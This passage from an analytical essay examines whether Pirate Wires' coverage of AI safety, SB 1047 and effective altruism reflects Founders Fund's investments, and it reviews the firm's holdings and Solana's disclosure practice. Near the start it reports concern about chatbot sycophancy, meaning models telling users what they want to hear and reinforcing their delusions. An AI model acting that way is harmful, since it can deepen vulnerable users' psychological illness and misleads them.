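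In a May 2025 interview described in TBPN Digest's *Mike Solana on DC culture shock, the Ezra Klein 'abundance' rebrand* (2025), Solana dismissed most predictions about AI as noise because forecasters gain attention by making strong claims. He was less worried about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers didn't intend, than about sycophancy, chatbots' habit of telling users what they want to hear. He thought a model that reinforced people's delusions could do real psychological damage, which is close to the danger Dodge's headline denies. The two positions are compatible if chatbots make existing illness worse without causing it, but Solana clearly considered the problem more serious than the headline suggests.

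His scepticism about forecasts is partly justified, because confident predictions do attract an audience. But it applies equally to predictions that AI will be harmless or make everyone rich, and it gives no reason to think the risk is small.

### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Fortune (2026) reported that federal prosecutors had charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with firearm and explosives offences. He also faced charges of attempted murder and arson. Nobody was hurt. A second attack on the house followed within days.

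Pirate Wires published *Assassination Culture* on 21 April as number 159 of its flagship letter. The subheading calls the attempts on Altman's life "a new cultural norm" and warns that "every one of us is now at risk", but doesn't mention AI safety advocates. Solana had been making a similar argument about politics since the previous year. In *Abundant Delusion* (2025), he wrote that the American left had entered a culture of violence. *Murder Is Bad*, written after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, appealed to moderate liberals to restore the taboo on celebrating such killings.

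"Norm" could mean that such attacks have become common or that people have come to accept them. There is little evidence that they have become common. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found "no clear trend of AI-related violence to date". In the one other recent case, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers".

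The second meaning has more support, including from Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent voice on AI risk who believes that AI will probably kill everyone. He condemned the attacks in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He was alarmed by polls in which large parts of the public no longer firmly opposed political violence, and by Instagram comments cheering the first attack. But he stressed that almost nobody acts on such feelings, and that the people cheering had reasons unrelated to human extinction.

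The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring violence. The NonZero Newsletter gives two examples. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the ideas of "the Doomers" have consequences. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's online posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period.

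The accusation most affected PauseAI and Stop AI, two protest groups that Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, described as facing questions after the attack. PauseAI's American branch had recently been demonstrating on Capitol Hill, a very conventional form of protest. Neither group is known to have replied specifically to Pirate Wires.

Weiss-Blatt may be right about what the suspect had read, but that doesn't mean people who sincerely expect a catastrophe should keep quiet about it. Solana used much the same defence in 2025, when readers worried that his articles on left-wing violence were "fanning the flames" and he replied that he was only describing reality. Safety advocates who condemn violence can say the same of their warnings about AI.

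### Anthropic and effective altruism in 2026

Pirate Wires covered the safety movement's funding again in July 2026, in two very different articles. The first was a news item about Resolution, a new nonprofit working to align AI with human interests. It reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had promised Resolution $160 million, and quoted the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The article said the money was a donation, not an investment, and compared it with Elon Musk's early gifts to OpenAI, which were about a quarter of the size. The headline put "AI Safety" in quotation marks, but the opening is otherwise plain reporting. Two years earlier, Gorrell and Ball had treated a sixteenth of that sum from the same funder as a sign of undue influence.

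The other article, *Misanthropic Altruism*, appeared on 30 July, republished from the magazine Compact. It attacks EA as a moral philosophy. It argues that people rightly love their own children more than distant strangers, while effective altruists treat this preference as a defect and would end up "dissolving America in the name of humanity". It also presents Anthropic as a future source of the movement's money. The company's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth once it goes public, which would add billions to the $1.25 billion that six EA-aligned funders distributed in 2025.

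The figures are a fair reason to track the funding, since a few funders with similar beliefs could come to dominate AI research and lobbying. But the philosophical argument doesn't weaken the case for AI safety, because someone who cares only about their own family has as much reason as any effective altruist to fear a technology that might kill them.

Pirate Wires published *Do Bots Have Feelings?* on 9 July. It discussed Anthropic's concern for the "wellbeing" of its AI model, Claude, alongside a Google DeepMind paper that warned of a coming fight over the welfare of AI systems.

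## Do its ties to venture capital explain its coverage of AI?

Founders Fund has put billions of dollars into AI and defence companies, some of which could lose money under laws like SB 1047. Solana, its marketing chief, edits Pirate Wires, which published two long attacks on that bill's backers. The firm's investments may have shaped this coverage, but Solana's own beliefs, his subscribers' tastes or his writers' honest judgment could have produced much the same articles. Comparing what the firm owned with what Pirate Wires was publishing at the time could help separate these explanations.

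### Founders Fund's AI and defence holdings

In April 2024, three months before the first articles on SB 1047, Founders Fund listed OpenAI, Scale AI, the coding start-up Cognition, DeepMind, Anduril and Palantir among its investments. The list includes both current and past holdings (Google bought DeepMind in 2014). It gives no dates or amounts, but some are available from company announcements and press reports.

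Scale AI, which prepares the data that developers use to train AI models, is one of the older investments. The company announced in August 2019 that Founders Fund had led a $100 million round that valued it at more than $1 billion. In 2025 Meta agreed to invest nearly $15 billion in Scale, and Founders Fund was among the early investors due a large payout, according to Weinberg's *The Investors Set to Win Big From Meta's Scale AI Deal*.

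The firm was slower to commit to OpenAI. The Information reported that it agreed in January 2023 to buy shares from existing holders at a $29 billion valuation. When OpenAI arranged another sale late that year at $86 billion, Founders Fund bought nothing more, and it was largely staying out of generative AI. By August 2025, however, it had joined an $8.3 billion round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, according to Smith (2025). The Information later described a strategy of a few concentrated AI bets, including OpenAI, the data-centre builder Crusoe and General Matter, a nuclear fuel company that started inside the firm. OpenAI (2026) did not name Founders Fund among the investors when it closed a $122 billion round in March 2026, but the firm may still hold its earlier shares.

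Founders Fund's stake in Anthropic is recent and certain. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and named Founders Fund as one of five co-leads behind the two main investors. It didn't say how much each investor had put in.

Founders Fund has put far more money into Anduril, which builds autonomous drones and other AI-powered equipment for the American military, than into any other company whose total is public. It co-led a $1.5 billion round in August 2024 that valued Anduril at $14 billion, according to *Founders Fund Co-Leads Anduril's $1.5 Billion Series F* (2024), an announcement by Cooley, the law firm that advised on the deal. Ten months later, Founders Fund supplied $1 billion of a $2.5 billion round that more than doubled the valuation, according to Mathews (2025), in *With massive funding round and $31 billion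 valuation*. In 2026, The Information found from financial documents that Founders Fund was adding about $624 million, which would bring its total to at least $2.6 billion.

Bloomberg Law's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the firm has raised $6 billion for later-stage companies, its largest fund so far. Outside investors, including sovereign wealth funds, put in $4.5 billion. The other $1.5 billion came from senior managers and employees, including Thiel. Employees who invested will gain or lose directly with the companies the fund invests in. Solana is senior enough that he may have invested, but whether he has a stake in this or any earlier fund is unknown.

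Founders Fund's holdings in summer 2024 matter most for the argument over SB 1047. The firm owned some shares in OpenAI, which opposed the bill. Scale, another of its holdings, sold data to the kind of developer the bill would have regulated. The Anduril round closed two weeks before Dean Ball's essay appeared, but the timing is probably a coincidence because SB 1047 dealt with developers of the largest AI models, not drone makers. Founders Fund therefore had a real interest in the bill's defeat, but a much smaller one than it would have had two years later.

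### Thiel's changing views on AI safety

Thiel once paid for AI safety research. In the 2000s he was one of the main donors to the Singularity Institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which studied how to keep a superhuman AI from harming people. He gave it more than $1 million in total and spoke at its conferences. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

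Thiel has since become hostile to the movement he helped fund. In a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he argued that constant talk of existential risk could frighten people into accepting a single world government, which he associates with the Antichrist. He developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. According to press accounts of leaked recordings, he told the audience that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wants to stop science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

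The lectures can't have prompted the SB 1047 articles, which came out a year earlier. But the lectures resemble Solana's attack on "celebrity safetyists" in his invitation to the 2024 Hereticon. Solana and Thiel have worked together since 2011, and either could easily have picked up the argument from the other. Solana also invited "doomers" to come and argue, however, which is much friendlier than Thiel's comparison of them to the Antichrist.

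### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations overlap, and more than one can be true. But they lead to somewhat different expectations:

- If the firm's money drives the coverage, Pirate Wires should be kindest to companies in the Founders Fund portfolio, and its tone should change as the firm buys and sells.
- If Solana's beliefs led him to both jobs and also drive the coverage, people who share his politics but not his employer should make the same arguments. He should also be willing to attack a portfolio company that offends those beliefs.
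- If subscribers drive it, Pirate Wires should stay close to what people in technology already think, whoever owns the company in question.
- If the writers judge each case on its merits, they should sometimes reach conclusions that are awkward for their own side, and should hold both sides to the same standard.

### The same case without the same employer

The libertarian magazine Reason made a very similar argument while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly. Its article *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* traces the bill to a radical faction of effective altruists, as Ball does. It objects that developers would have to prove in advance that a model could never cause critical damage, and predicts that the new state regulator would probably hire "doomers" like the people who wrote the bill. Ball similarly warns that those who draft a law are often well placed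 to get a gatekeeping job enforcing it.

Reason goes further than Ball in one respect, by comparing SB 1047 to a federal proposal from another advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, that would have let a single official halt the whole frontier AI industry for six months. Reason concedes that the Californian bill is milder but argues that its vague wording could have a similar effect. Pirate Wires was therefore not the harshest critic of the bill's backers.

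By Ball's count, hundreds of academics and several congressional Democrats also opposed SB 1047. Some had other ties to the industry. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna represent Silicon Valley, and Fei-Fei Li had a venture-backed start-up. But they had no known reason to protect Founders Fund in particular, and the Democrats are not libertarians. An editor with no job in venture capital could plausibly have commissioned both Pirate Wires articles.

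This is good evidence that nobody needed Founders Fund's money to reach these opinions. It is weaker evidence about Pirate Wires itself, because an editor's interests can influence which true or reasonable articles he runs. Ball may have believed every word of his essay, but Solana may still have been keener to publish it than an equally good defence of the bill.

### Articles about companies in the portfolio

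Coverage of Anthropic offers the best test so far. When Anthropic came to view SB 1047 more favourably after amendments, Founders Fund held shares in OpenAI and had no known stake in Anthropic, so attacking the bill suited its investments. By July 2026, Founders Fund had co-led Anthropic's February round. If the coverage followed the holdings, Pirate Wires should have become more polite to Anthropic, but it republished *Misanthropic Altruism*, which presents the Anthropic founders' wealth as future funding for a movement that would dissolve America.

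The article probably did Anthropic no commercial harm, since companies that buy its coding tools are unlikely to care where its founders give their money. It also came from another magazine, so nobody at Pirate Wires had to write it. But Solana, whose job is to keep founders on good terms with the firm, ran an attack on the beliefs of founders the firm had just backed. His politics explain that much better than financial interest does.

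The evidence on OpenAI and data centres is mixed. Blake Dodge's article denying that ChatGPT causes psychosis defended the main product of OpenAI, in which Founders Fund owned shares, but Solana's own complaint about sycophantic chatbots also applied to ChatGPT. The article that played down data centres' water use suited Founders Fund, which had money in Crusoe, while Dodge's report from the Hill and Valley Forum suited it less. These articles are too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

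No comparable test exists for Anduril. Solana names several companies to show that he covers the industry honestly, but Anduril, OpenAI and Scale are not among them. He does name Facebook, which Founders Fund lists among its investments, but he doesn't describe what Pirate Wires wrote about it. His attack on Google's Gemini did not hurt Founders Fund financially, because Google had bought DeepMind ten years earlier. He may simply have had no complaint about Anduril, which represents much of what he admires.

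Timing also counts against a simple financial explanation. Pirate Wires published its most sustained criticism of AI safety advocates in the summer of 2024, when Founders Fund had until recently avoided most of the generative AI sector. The firm then invested much more in the sector, but the AI articles Solana picked as his favourites of 2025 were about water, driverless cars and mental illness. A broader financial explanation could still hold, because any venture capital firm owns parts of many young companies, hopes to own parts of more, and would therefore prefer light regulation. But that preference would lead to almost exactly the same coverage as Solana's beliefs would, so it is impossible to tell the two apart from the coverage.

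### Beliefs, subscribers and judgment

Solana's libertarian beliefs came before his job, since his interest in seasteading led him to Thiel. Given those beliefs, he would probably have disliked SB 1047 wherever he worked. He has also kept opinions that Thiel doesn't share, such as contempt for Donald Trump, whom Thiel prominently supported in 2016.

But Solana has spent fifteen years at the firm, and nobody can say what he would think if he had stayed in publishing. Thiel also has a reputation for surrounding himself with people who think as he does. A firm that hires this way has little need to give orders, and there is no documented order from Founders Fund about anything in Pirate Wires. Solana may hold his opinions sincerely and still find them easier to keep because his employer has never had a reason to object.

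The influence of subscribers is harder to assess. Solana writes that the more he and his writers follow their own interests, "the more popular we become". If so, his taste matches his readers', and outsiders can't tell which he is following. The SB 1047 dispute offers a small clue. Polling reported by Astral Codex Ten found strong support for the bill among technology workers, but investors and most founders who spoke up opposed it. Pirate Wires sided with the investors and founders. Solana's appeal for rich subscribers and corporate accounts suggests these are the readers he most wants, but he already agreed with them before he had anything to sell them. Figures on which articles bring in subscriptions would help, but Pirate Wires doesn't publish any.

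Some of Pirate Wires' coverage looks like independent judgment. It corrected Gorrell's article on a point that had made Dan Hendrycks look worse, its report on the AI safety nonprofit Resolution was mostly neutral, and Ball was willing to debate the bill with one of its sponsors. It was less consistent about conflicts of interest. It ran a separate article on Hendrycks's start-up, but Ball's essay didn't mention Li's. A writer with no financial interest can be just as one-sided, but someone weighing each case on its merits would not treat conflicts of interest so unevenly.

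Of the four explanations, shared belief fits the most evidence, including the Anthropic article, which the financial explanation doesn't account for well. Subscriber demand for such articles probably strengthens it. The financial tie could still slightly affect which articles Solana doesn't commission, but those can't be examined.

### Disclosure in three articles

Readers don't need to know an editor's motives to be owed the facts about his interests. Solana showed that he understands this on 22 November 2024 (some later accounts date the story to December), when Pirate Wires (2024) accused the prediction market Kalshi of paying influencers to portray the head of its rival, Polymarket, as a criminal. He opened with a note calling himself "almost laughably conflicted" and listed four reasons:

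- Polymarket paid for advertisements in the Pirate Wires daily newsletter and on its podcast.
- Founders Fund had invested in Polymarket.
- A Kalshi employee who featured in the story had recently interviewed for a job at Pirate Wires and then withdrawn.
- Pirate Wires had worked on an article with Kalshi's chief executive.

This disclosure is about as full as a reader could ask for. Solana added that the conflicts had at first made him not want to publish, and he told readers to judge the story accordingly. They had reason to check it carefully, because it damaged a competitor of both his advertiser and his employer's investment. But the story was at least partly right, since Kalshi's chief executive soon admitted on a podcast that the company had enlisted influencers against Polymarket.

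He had been much less careful in July. *We Are the Media Now* opens by defending Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, who had announced that the company would not consider race or sex in hiring. TechCrunch had published two critical articles about Wang, which Solana calls "hit jobs" by an activist press. He never mentions Founders Fund in the essay, although the firm had led Scale's 2019 funding round and he had worked there for almost eight years by then. He would very likely have defended Wang anyway, since he regularly writes against considering race or sex in hiring. But readers deciding whether TechCrunch had been unfair would have wanted to know that he worked for one of Wang's investors. The omission is worse because he also argues in the essay that readers should trust Pirate Wires.

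Solana may think an opinion column needs less disclosure than an investigation, though many editors would disagree. By his own account in November, an investment by Founders Fund is a conflict worth declaring. The Polymarket note makes it harder to excuse the Scale omission as ignorance of the rule, but the note came four months later, and he may have become stricter by then.

Ball's essay on SB 1047 is a less clear case. He says conflicts of interest arise easily when one person is "pushing forward academic research, public policy, and startups at the same time", but he doesn't mention Solana's second job or Founders Fund's shares in OpenAI. Ball was a guest with no known connection to Founders Fund, so it was Pirate Wires' responsibility, not his, to add a note.

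Pirate Wires was right to treat Hendrycks's conflict of interest as more serious than Solana's. Hendrycks led an organisation that helped to write a law, and a law binds everyone. He also owned a known stake in a company that might have sold services to the developers the law covered. Solana only edits a publication, which people can ignore or stop paying for. He wrote neither of the two SB 1047 articles, and his financial interest in OpenAI's success, beyond keeping his job, is unknown.

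But a more serious conflict calls for a stronger remedy, and Hendrycks gave up his shares. The most anyone could reasonably ask of Solana was a sentence at the top of the Pirate Wires essay about the bill, disclosing his job at Founders Fund and the firm's holding in OpenAI, much like the note he wrote for the Kalshi story three months later. Nobody could reasonably expect him to resign from the firm over the essay.
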